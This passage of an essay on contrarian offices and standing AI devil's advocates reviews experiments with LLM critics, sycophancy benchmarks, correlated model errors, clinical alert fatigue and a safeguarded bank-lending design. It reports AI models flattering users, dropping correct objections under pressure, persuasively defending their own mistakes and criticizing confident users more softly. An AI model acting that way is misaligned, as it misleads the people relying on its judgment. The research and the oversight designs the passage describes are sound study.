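| 2005–13, Benedict XVI | 11.7 | 5.3 |
| 2013–16, Francis | 9.2 | 8.7 |

Beatifications had already tripled under John Paul II before the reform, so the loss of the promoter's objections can't explain that increase. After the reform they doubled under the same pope, which fits the idea that the promoter had been holding candidates back. Canonizations stayed close to their old rate for 15 years and then jumped. This delay is only weak evidence against the promoter's influence, because candidates normally have to be beatified first and may then wait many years to be canonized.

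The backlog of people beatified but not yet canonized explains much of the later rise in canonizations. It grew from 105 to 344 under John Paul II. Barro, McCleary and McQuoid (2010), in *Economics of Sainthood (a preliminary investigation)*, estimated that an increase of this size would by itself add about 2.9 canonizations a year.

The 1983 reform also cut the number of miracles required from two to one for both beatification and canonization, gave local bishops a larger role, and dropped a rule that normally required a 50-year wait after a candidate's death. Dropping the waiting rule probably mattered less than the other changes. Barro and colleagues found that 27 of 263 people beatified between 1625 and 1982 had been dead for less than 50 years, compared with 54 of 345 from 1983 to 2009.

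The pope's own wishes mattered too. Barro and McCleary compared the choices of 38 popes since 1590, allowing for the length of each reign, the number of Catholics in each region and other factors. John Paul II beatified seven times as many people as earlier popes would have in the same circumstances, and canonized four times as many. Benedict XVI beatified four times as many as the popes before John Paul II would have, but the number he canonized was normal for the backlog he inherited.

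Barro and McCleary think the Church also makes saints to compete with Protestant churches, especially in Latin America. They found that popes beatified more people where the two faiths competed closely, in some cases as much as 50 percent more. That effect is substantial but far too small to explain a sevenfold increase. In *Opening the Fifth Seal: Catholic Martyrs and Forces of Religious Competition* (2020), McCleary and Barro explain the growing number of martyrs in the same way, and add that the Church has widened its definition of martyrdom.

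This statistical work can't isolate the promoter's effect, because it compares whole papacies. John Paul II reigned before and after the reform, and every later pope has worked under it. The sevenfold increase therefore combines the effects of his enthusiasm for new saints, the easier rules on miracles, and the loss of the official opponent.

Even if historians knew exactly how many extra saints the reform produced, they would not know how many were mistakes, because a cheaper procedure lets supporters bring forward good candidates whose cases they could not previously afford. To judge the promoter's work, historians would need to examine the abandoned cases and estimate how many of those candidates would have succeeded under the new rules.

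### A trial with random assignment

An institution could get better evidence by deciding at random which proposals its critic reviews:

1. Authors submit a finished proposal without knowing whether the critic will see it.
2. The decision-maker records a provisional decision and a level of confidence.
3. A computer assigns the proposal at random, either to the critic or to a colleague who spends the same time on an ordinary review.
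4. The decision-maker records a final decision, a new level of confidence and the reasons for any change.
5. On a date fixed at the start, judges who don't know which review a proposal received assess how it turned out.

The ordinary review is important because people often change their minds when they look at something twice, so the critic should get credit only for changes beyond those the ordinary review produces. Proposals that could cause a disaster should go to the critic automatically and stay out of the trial.

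Such a trial could show fairly quickly whether the critic changes decisions. If an ordinary review changed 10 percent of decisions and the critic changed 25 percent, about 100 proposals in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Showing that the critic prevents serious errors would take far longer. In the earlier example, the office's objections led to the correction of 1.5 errors in every 100 assessments, which would reduce the error rate from 5 to 3.5 percent. Detecting that would take about 2,800 proposals in each group, and the Control Department writes only dozens of papers a year.

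The institution could learn more from fewer cases by planting proposals that contain a serious flaw, much as Homeland Security staff tested airport checkpoints by trying to smuggle weapons through them. If the critic finds the flaw and the decision-maker approves the proposal anyway, the office may well be a formality. Someone would have to stop the planted proposals before anyone acted on them, and an invented flaw may be easier to spot than a real one.

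The trial would miss any improvement that comes from authors taking more care because the critic might read their work, since proposals in both groups would improve. To measure this effect, the institution would have to introduce the critic in some departments and not others, again at random.

No published study appears to have tested a permanent contrarian office in this way. The closest studies are laboratory experiments, such as the one by Greitemeyer and colleagues on failing investments. In a laboratory, researchers can control who hears an objection, but the groups are temporary, so the results can't show what happens when the same critic has been objecting for ten years.

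Agencies rarely do even simpler evaluations. A 2013 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed regular, open evaluation among the main requirements for a successful dissent procedure, and POGO says it may be the one most often overlooked. When the commission shortened its reviews, it could have randomly assigned new dissents to the old procedure or the faster one and compared the results. But it receives so few dissents that a proper comparison would have taken many years unless several agencies had run the trial together.

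## What AI devil's advocates have done in trials with people

Researchers can easily test AI critics by random assignment, which agencies have rarely done with their human critics. They give the same large language model to some groups and not to others, and they can record everything it writes. Most of the experiments bring strangers together for a single session, so they show how people first react to an AI critic.

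### How a language model becomes a critic

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which the devil's advocate was GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model much weaker than newer ones. Groups of three people recruited online read about a criminal defendant, and each member predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. They then saw a prediction by another program, RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and made their final predictions.

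The researchers had to settle four things about the critic:

- What it opposes. Two versions argued against the prediction most members had made at first, and two argued against RiskComp's.
- What it sees. Every version received the defendant's profile and the prediction it had to attack, but no information about how the researchers had trained RiskComp.
- When it speaks. The static versions posted three short critiques at the start of the discussion. The interactive versions could join in throughout.
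- Whether it can answer back. After each chat message, an interactive version checked whether the writer was analysing the case and agreed with the prediction under attack. If so, it challenged the writer's reasoning in a sentence or two.

Later designers tried to make the critic less annoying. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had their critic speak after every eighth message, ask questions more often than it made assertions, and check that it wasn't repeating itself.

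In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) let a model decide when to object. After each message, GPT-5 scored three actions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: summarizing the discussion, encouraging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate. It took the highest-scoring action only if the score was above 70. Devil's advocacy scored well when people agreed quickly without exploring alternatives.

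### Accuracy and reliance on other AI advice

Chiang and colleagues had deliberately given RiskComp a weakness by leaving Black defendants with relatively few earlier crimes out of its training data. In the cases the groups could receive, it was right about only 37.5 percent of such defendants, compared with 62.5 percent of the others. Ideally, a critic would have led people to reject RiskComp's advice mainly when it was wrong.

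The experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups. Of the four versions, only the interactive critic that opposed RiskComp significantly improved accuracy. It raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations, probably about one more correct prediction in every 16. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.002 to 0.269, so the true gain could be close to zero. With four versions to compare, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong perhaps one time in six.

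No version significantly reduced the groups' reliance on RiskComp when it was wrong. Accuracy improved mainly for the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on, not for those where people most needed a warning. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the critic might have helped more with the latter if it had been given information about the training data. Human critics have the same difficulty when they can see only a finished assessment.

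The versions that opposed the human majority had no significant effect on accuracy. This weakens the case for a standing AI critic, which would mostly have to challenge people's proposals. But the researchers thought GPT-3.5-turbo might not have argued persuasively enough, so a current model could do better.

Córdova and colleagues found a much larger gain with a newer model, GPT-5. They gave 138 groups of three a hiring problem with one correct answer, and divided the facts so that each member's information favoured a different candidate. All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6 percent of groups without AI and 56.5 percent of groups with it, whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. GPT-5 could read the discussion but not the candidates' ratings, so it could not have just given people the answer.

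It is unclear how much of this gain came from devil's advocacy, because the same program also summarized discussions and encouraged quiet members. The researchers also counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with the program were much more likely to agree unanimously on some candidate. So the program may have helped partly by bringing people to agreement, which is almost the opposite of a devil's advocate's usual purpose.

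The groups also began with different preferences, so Córdova and colleagues did not test the situation in which an institution most needs a critic, when everyone shares the same mistaken view.

None of these experiments is a good test of whether an AI critic makes people consider more options, because the researchers fixed the two or three options in advance. Córdova and colleagues did measure whether people shared more of what they knew. When the program wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 facts about the best candidate that only one of them had known, compared with 1.7 without the program. Private messages produced no significant increase.

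### A trial in Kenyan clinics

The closest thing to a field trial of a permanent AI critic took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during a visit and compares them with national guidelines. It shows a green, yellow or red alert depending on whether it finds a problem, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The tool challenges professionals' real decisions every working day, but it is not a devil's advocate because it objects only when it detects something wrong.

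*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians had to request feedback from an earlier version of the tool and did so in only about 60 percent of visits. The later version reads the notes in the background, so even clinicians who feel sure of a diagnosis get a check. The Church had a similar reason for requiring objections even when a candidate's case looked obvious.

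*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers, who are mid-level practitioners, to use records with the AI tool and 51 to use records without it. The tool led to more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans, as judged by reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had used it.

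Patients did not measurably benefit. The medical news site ReachMD reported that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a useful improvement. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1.5 percent would take more than 10,000 patients in each group. The trial gives good evidence that AI criticism can improve professionals' decisions, but leaves open whether the better decisions improved patients' health.

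No published trial appears to have put an AI devil's advocate to work in a court, a government department or a company's regular decisions.

### Feelings of safety and annoyance

Lee and colleagues studied whether an AI critic could help a junior person disagree with senior colleagues. They divided 96 Korean participants into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. The juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' opinion of them.

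Each group discussed one decision without AI and another with it. In half the groups, the AI made only its own objections. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. The juniors then rated their experience on a seven-point scale:

| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI made its own objections | AI also relayed the junior's views |
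|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Rated the overall experience highly | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the AI raised its own objections, juniors felt less marginalized and happier with the discussion, but no safer. One junior was glad not to be the only person who stood out. When the AI relayed juniors' views instead, they felt less safe than with no AI, although relaying was meant to protect them more. Some had expected the AI to draw more attention to their ideas, but saw the group overlook those ideas. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn before it would post their point.

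Groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80 percent of the time, and Lee and colleagues say the AI's objections left final decisions largely unchanged. The juniors were therefore more satisfied with discussions they had hardly influenced. George Ball's objections to the Vietnam War similarly did little to change decisions. An organization that judged its AI critic by how included junior staff felt could easily miss that consulting it had become a ritual.

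The study had only 12 juniors in each AI condition, and they role-played for an hour or two. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an early report on a similar experiment, includes a quote from a junior that is almost identical to one in the later study, so the two probably share participants and should not count as independent evidence.

A critic can also improve decisions while making people feel worse about them. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the groups with the most accurate predictions rated their own performance lowest. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 in groups without a critic. The researchers suspect that constant argument caused some discomfort. These groups had the only version of the critic that helped, and a manager who relied on a satisfaction survey might have removed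 it.

### Whether people discount an artificial critic

Some of the seniors in Lee and colleagues' study discounted the AI. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." But the AI was sometimes passing on a junior colleague's sincere opinion, which these seniors ignored without knowing whose it was. Charlan Nemeth's experiments suggest that sincere dissent makes people think harder than assigned dissent does. If so, relaying a junior's view through an AI may make it less persuasive. However, Lee and colleagues did not test whether seniors would also have rejected the same messages under the junior's name.

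The quality of the arguments also matters. Chiang and colleagues told participants that a devil's advocate, shown in the chat as a red skull, would join their discussion. People generally answered its questions anyway, and some said it had made good points. They lost patience when it repeated itself or kept asking about facts they hadn't been given, and one participant suggested, "Let the devil dance by its own".

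An artificial critic may have some advantages over a human one. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) points out that human devil's advocates often struggle to argue for things they don't believe, and that constantly opposing colleagues strains relationships. A program can make the best case it can find for either side, and it doesn't depend on good relationships with colleagues.

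Researchers could measure how much people discount an AI by telling some groups that an objection came from a program and others that the same objection came from a person. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used part of this design. Human and AI advisers argued for randomly assigned positions, and the people they advised were not told which kind of adviser they had. Adding groups that were told would show how much the label matters.

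### Models that give up a correct objection

Language models tend to agree with or flatter the person they are talking to, a weakness called sycophancy that could ruin an AI critic. Suppose an AI critic warns that a project's budget leaves out maintenance, and the project's director replies, "I've done this for 20 years, and it's fine." The critic should keep its objection, because the director has given no new evidence, but should drop it if the director produces a signed maintenance contract.

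*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on this ability, among others. Another AI played a user who wrote five messages and adapted its pressure to the model's replies. In the 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, the models gave way to pressure without good reason 33 percent of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 14 to 46 percent. When other kinds of sycophancy, such as undeserved praise, were also counted, the failure rate ranged from 26.2 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

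These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that one of the eight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed. The models were also acting as general assistants and had not been told to be critics. But about 94 percent of the failures came after the model's first reply, so if a critic can answer back, a test of only its first objection would miss most failures of this kind.

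Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling the models to put accuracy first greatly reduced how often they gave way to pressure, to an average of 5 percent of conversations. GPT-6-Astra's overall failure rate fell from 27.4 to 3.1 percent. The firmer models still changed their positions whenever the user gave them good reason to.

They did become colder. In conversations that tested whether a model acknowledged people's feelings, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent. That would be a less serious fault in a critic of budgets than in a chatbot that talks to distressed people, but the Control Department's experience in Israel suggests that a harsh critic can lose the cooperation it needs. Warmer instructions avoided the coldness in the four models tested but left more sycophancy, with failure rates of 8.2 percent for GPT-6-Astra and 24.9 percent for Gemini.

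A model that changes its answer when challenged may be correcting a mistake rather than being sycophantic. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an older finding that asking "are you sure?" made models change 46 percent of their answers. But *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models had enough space to finish their reasoning, pushback led them to correct mistakes more often than to abandon correct answers. Limiting an AI critic to very short replies may therefore make it worse at telling good rebuttals from bad ones.

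A model can also defend its mistakes persuasively. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to recommend a clothing brand for investment. When they checked its work, it often responded by trying harder to persuade them. An AI critic that did this could talk people out of a sound plan.

The way someone presents a proposal may also affect the criticism. According to TechTarget, the UK's AI Security Institute found almost no sycophancy when people put a claim to a model as a question. When they stated the same claim as fact, the sycophancy rate was 24 percentage points higher, and the gap grew as they sounded more certain. A confident chief executive might therefore get weaker criticism than a hesitant analyst with the same plan. Under the test for capture, such a critic would be captured even if nobody had tried to influence it, because its objections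 would depend partly on who proposed the plan.

### Repeated use

A standing AI critic would have to keep people's attention for years, and the experiments on AI devil's advocates provide almost no evidence on whether it could. Chiang and colleagues' groups discussed eight defendants in one session, and even in that time people began to ignore repeated arguments. Lee and colleagues' participants had a single 20-minute discussion with the AI, and Córdova and colleagues' groups made one decision.

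The best evidence on repeated use comes from a study of personal advice, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The study assigned 1,364 participants to an AI that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those given an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, about subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

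Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups, so being challenged did not drive people away. This is mildly encouraging, but participants received a bonus for finishing, and the AI was questioning their private choices, not delaying a project their colleagues wanted. Measures such as mood and certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. People with the challenging AI were less inclined to act on its advice than people with the agreeable AI were.

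In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly with all three kinds of AI, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the agreeable one. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. If an organization lets staff choose between its critic and a friendlier assistant, many will probably stop consulting the critic, including some who need it most.

Other AI prompts can lose some of their effect within weeks. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), 31 people used AI prompts for 28 days to encourage their fitness practice. They kept up their performance, but their rate of improvement levelled off after about two weeks, and their comments suggested that they had grown used to the prompts. Fitness prompts are only distantly comparable to AI critics, though, because they urge much the same thing every day, while a good critic should raise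 different points about each proposal.

People could tire of an AI critic faster than of a human one. An AI's objections are so easy to produce that an organization may ask for far more than anyone has time to consider, and they may soon sound alike. The Kenyan trial lasted long enough for clinicians to get used to the alerts, but an average over the whole period can't show whether clinicians heeded the alerts less by the end. To find out, researchers would have to compare how people respond to equally strong objections in the first month and a year later.

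## Building the same safeguards around a standing AI critic

Some company directors already use AI as a devil's advocate. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that a director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks an AI to argue against every deal, and that one chief executive has an AI play an activist investor. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent for boardroom work. Its executives and directors reportedly use it to plan agendas, prepare for high-level meetings and counter human bias.

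The director who wants a case against every deal can still skip one that a friend has proposed, or reword the request until the objections sound milder, and perhaps nobody else would know. A standing AI critic, meaning an AI system permanently assigned to argue against an organization's proposals before anyone decides them, needs rules that the people under criticism can't change so easily. The eight features that protect human critics carry over unevenly:

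| Feature | What it becomes for an AI critic | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory objection | No vote until the AI has examined the proposal | Yes, easily |
| Separate reporting line | An outsider configures the AI, and decision-makers get its output unedited | In a new form |
| Control of the agenda | A fixed rule decides which objections people see first | In a new form |
| Access to evidence | Permission to read files, and a log of what the AI read | In a new form, with some gains |
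| Staffing rules | Choosing and replacing the model | Only if the models make different mistakes |
| Duty to reply | A named person answers a limited number of objections | No, if copied unchanged |
| Career protection | Control over rewording, retraining, replacing and switching off | In a new form |
| Publicity | Release of objections, replies and changes to the AI | Yes, mostly |

### What software makes easier

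A canonization was void if the promoter took no part in it. An organization can enforce a similar rule with software that blocks an approval from being recorded until the AI's objections are on file. Reviewing one more proposal takes the AI little extra work, so nobody has to choose which proposals to exempt. But the AI should rate how serious its best objection is and be free to report that it found nothing serious, so that its objections remain informative.

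An AI can examine every proposal, but people can't read everything it writes. Whoever decides which objections appear on the first page therefore controls the agenda. A rule fixed in advance could select the three objections with the largest possible loss, and the rest could stay in a file that auditors can search.

Access is the safeguard that could improve the most. The last chapter of the Israeli historians' book suggests that automated analysis could "level the playing field" between the small Control Department and the Research Division. Critics could search the data for unusual patterns and also look for ideas that outside experts discuss but the organization doesn't.

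The chapter also recommends collecting data on the organization itself. The devil's advocates in Dutch military intelligence did this by checking their service's past forecasts. More than 80 percent had been accurate, and accuracy depended more on the question's complexity than on the team's resources. An AI critic could keep such a record up to date, so leaders would know how often the people it criticizes are wrong.

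The gap in size may not shrink, though, because the people being criticized can use the same tools. In an army collection on the 7 October attack, Tzachi Davidi argues that new information networks and AI tools increased Aman's output and pace but weakened its structures of responsibility and control. An AI critic also can't read information that was never written down.

An organization can publish an AI's objections sooner than a person's, after removing customers' secrets, because doing so exposes no dissenter to reprisal. It should disclose more than the critic's existence. AlgorithmWatch points out in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* that governments' public registers of AI tools give only a limited picture of how the tools may influence decisions. Yearly counts of objections, replies and changed decisions would give outsiders a fuller picture.

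### Protecting a critic that has no career

In *The Devil's Advocate*, Roberts calls an AI critic "a devil without a career to lose". Her company, Dragonfly Thinking, has been experimenting with one. An AI doesn't face a promotion board, so it has no career reason to play down a serious problem by writing that it "merits monitoring".

But the owner of an AI critic can do things to it that no general can do to a major, such as rewording its instructions overnight, retraining it, replacing it with a more agreeable model or switching it off. Each of these can pass for maintenance. If a manager changes "make the strongest case for rejection" to "offer constructive suggestions", every later paper will be softer, and there will be no officer to complain to a grievance board. Retraining the AI on users' ratings could unintentionally have the same effect, because users may give low ratings to objections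 that delay their projects.

Protection therefore has to cover changes to the critic. Someone outside the criticized unit should approve each change, and a log should record the old and new versions, who asked for the change and why. The organization can then run both versions on the same past proposals and compare their objections. It can't make this comparison with a person, because a red team officer can't review the same plan afresh both with and without a promotion at stake.

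An AI critic's reporting line should specify who may change its configuration and who receives its output before anyone edits it. An independent configuration won't help much if the proposer's assistant weakens the objections when summarizing them for busy executives. The company that supplies the model also has some control, because it may update the model without asking, so a contract should fix the version or require notice of changes.

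The people who run an AI critic still have careers that can suffer for what it says. An engineer who refuses to soften the critic's instructions when a senior manager asks needs the same protection as any other dissenter.

### Changing the model

Replacing a human critic brings in someone with different experience, but replacing an AI model brings a fresh view only if the new model makes different mistakes. Suppose two critics each miss 40 percent of serious flaws. Together they will miss only 16 percent if their mistakes are independent, but still 40 percent if they miss the same flaws.

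Recent measurements suggest that models' mistakes overlap a great deal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

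effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Across three sets of questions, the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes and people were worth 4.0 to 5.8.

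Forecasting is closer to the work of a contrarian office. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about events with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

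Those models are now old, but better ones may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

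The exact figures depend on the method. Two models may fail on the same question because they share a blind spot or because the question is hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the estimate also changes with the set of models compared. Kohli accounted for question difficulty and found that it explained little of the panel's poor performance.

An AI critic from another company won't necessarily have a different view. In the fact-checking experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. A second stage of checking improved the results by 10 points when its errors differed most from the first judge's and by 3 points when they differed least, though the experiment compared only six combinations.

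Retraining the same model may help even less. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a second copy of a judge, trained the same way from a different random starting point, added only about a tenth of what an independent judge would. Even a different type of AI may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialized decision models and language models tended to err in the same places.

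*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that an AI had written. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by a strong model from another company together found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the outside model's greater skill. A weaker outside model scored no higher than the original model.

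An organization should therefore choose a replacement by testing candidates on the organization's past mistakes. If the present critic caught 12 of 20 flawed proposals, a candidate that catches ten, including six of the eight it missed, would be a better second critic than one that catches the same 12. The critic should also be a different model from the one staff use to draft proposals, or it may be reviewing its own reasoning.

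Engelland (2026), in *AI as executive advisor*, instead proposes that AI play a panel of disagreeing characters, because leaders can easily ignore a single adviser or exploit its convenient answers. The characters may produce a wider range of arguments, but if one model plays them all, they could all miss the same flaw. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) reports that even 16 separate models provided the equivalent of only 1.69 points of view on average across 15 cases with no single correct answer, compared with 1.43 for one model answering the same case repeatedly. Agreement on such cases isn't necessarily a mistake, but a leader who consulted all 16 models would have received far fewer than 16 points of view.

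Models may also share the institution's mistakes. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis. Spiro found that human forecasters before ChatGPT's release tended to err on the same kinds of subjects as the models later did, which hints at a common source, though the comparison covered only five subjects. A critic trained on human writing may be least able to question what nearly everyone believes.

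### Free objections and costly answers

The duty to reply suits places where objections are rare, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI can write 15 objections to one proposal within minutes. If a department makes 20 proposals a month and each reply takes 20 minutes, answering every objection would take 100 hours a month, and managers would soon look for a quicker way.

The closest long-run evidence of how professionals might respond to a standing AI critic comes from hospitals. Many prescribing systems interrupt a doctor with a warning and ask for a reason if the doctor wants to go ahead. Most of these warnings, though, come from simple rules, and they are much shorter than an AI's critique.

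The computer system at a large Alabama hospital issued 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, and staff overrode 98.9 percent of them (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). The most common reason, given in 43 percent of overrides, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Physicians told the researchers informally that they often expected a false alarm and chose a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

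Many of the overrides were probably right. In 70 percent of cases the patient had already received the drug, and fewer than 10 percent of the alerts concerned the exact drug listed as an allergy. More worryingly, staff overrode 98.5 percent of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones, which comes close to ritualization.

Doctors override other alerts somewhat less often. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction warnings and estimated an average override rate of 79.8 percent. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 to more than 90 percent, so the override rate alone can't show whether doctors are ignoring good advice. Only five of the studies examined what happened to patients.

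Staff may also put off dealing with a critic's objection. In the study *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6 percent of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. They most often said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These plans may have been sensible, but they are useful replies only if someone later checks that the doctors carried them out.

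Doctors' acceptance of automated alerts does not always decline over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about certain painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63 percent, and the rate was 60 percent in both 2020 and 2024. They accepted 96 percent of alerts for patients who had never taken such a drug and 40 percent for patients who had.

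These alerts were rare, averaging fewer than 500 a year, and usually gave the doctor new information about the particular patient. The allergy alerts were much more frequent and mostly repeated a warning that experience had already contradicted. The two studies differ in many other ways, but they suggest that an AI critic should have a small quota of objections. Each objection should cite evidence that the proposal leaves out and state what would answer it.

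A manager might still have another AI write the replies. This could be useful, since a program can find the relevant contract faster than a person can, and its draft may be more accurate than a tired manager's. But if the manager only clicks "approve", the two programs have exchanged arguments without any person thinking about the decision. Because every reply would be fluent and specific, this ritual would be harder to detect than the one behind the promoters' standard letters to Rome. No published study appears to have tested how AI-drafted replies affect decisions.

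A ban on AI drafting would be hard to enforce. The organization could instead let AI collect the evidence but require a named manager to state the decision in two sentences and defend it aloud if asked. Auditors could also send the committee a planted case in which some replies are attached to the wrong objections. If no members notice, they are probably not reading the replies.

### A lending committee with an AI critic

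No bank or purchasing department appears to have published a full design for a standing AI critic. Suppose a regional bank has a five-member committee that decides on about 200 business loans a year. It could set up its critic like this:

1. **Trigger.** The AI examines every loan that would bring a borrower's total debt to the bank above $1 million, and a random one in 20 of the smaller ones. The loan system won't release money until the AI's paper is on file.
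2. **Evidence.** The AI can read the whole loan file, the borrower's payment history and the bank's records of past losses. It writes a provisional view before it sees the loan officer's recommendation. A log lists every document it opened.
3. **Recipient.** All five members receive the paper unedited, at the same time as the loan officer. The secretary of the board's risk committee, whose pay doesn't depend on how much the bank lends, controls the AI's instructions.
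4. **Reply rule.** The AI may raise up to three objections. The loan officer answers each within three working days, and a committee member who did not work on the loan decides whether the answer meets the point. The loan waits until then. In an emergency, the chair can approve it without an answer but has to sign a note giving the reason.
5. **Change log.** The risk committee approves any change to the instructions, model, permissions or quota. Before it does, the old and new versions review the same 40 past loans, of which 20 failed and 20 were repaid.
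6. **Yearly audit.** Outside auditors plant a few flawed applications, read a random sample of objections and replies, and check whether officers kept the promises in their replies.

At 20 minutes each, 600 replies would take officers about 200 hours a year, or one hour per loan. That seems reasonable for loans of this size.

Suppose a warehouse company asks for a five-year loan of $4 million. The AI finds that 55 percent of the company's revenue comes from one customer, whose contract ends in 14 months. The officer could answer, "The relationship is strong and we will monitor it." The member should reject that answer, because it would fit almost any borrower. A signed renewal would answer the objection. If there is none, the committee could lend $2 million now and the rest when the customer renews.

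A manager whose bonus depends on lending could try to weaken each part of the arrangement:

| Part | What the manager could do | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Lend $900,000 to each of two companies with the same owner | A yearly search for shared owners, and an unusual number of loans just under $1 million |
| Evidence | Replace the customer's contract with a short summary | The log shows that the AI never opened the contract |
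| Recipient | Have an assistant send members a "digest" of the objections | Members' copies differ from the stored original |
| Reply rule | Send fluent replies that an AI wrote and nobody read | Members miss swapped replies, or officers can't explain their answers |
| Change log | Describe softer instructions as a "style update" | The new version catches nine of the 20 failed loans, and the old one caught 16 |
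| Yearly audit | Find out which applications the auditors planted and warn the officers | Officers handle planted applications much better than similar real ones |

The manager could also make the AI more aggressive. If it raised three trivial objections to every loan, members would soon stop reading them, just as doctors ignore allergy alerts. The test would reveal this because the new version would rate many of the 20 repaid loans as dangerous. Small changes in the score mean little, since a model's answers to the same question may vary from day to day. The bank should also keep some test loans secret from the people who adjust the AI, or they could tune it to pass the test.

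A critic can also fail by accident. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* describes an organization with well-developed controls whose medical alerts still malfunctioned for ten days. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that went off when physicians started a task before the pharmacists had finished their part. The bank's critic could similarly read each file before the borrower's accounts arrive, then object that they are missing. A daily count of objections by type would show this within a week or two.

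These checks work only if the board wants to know the results. A chief executive who chooses the risk committee's members could get softer instructions for the AI critic approved openly, and the log would record a decision that nobody was willing to challenge. Giving a banking regulator the right to read the log would make this riskier for the chief executive.

### Who should own an objection

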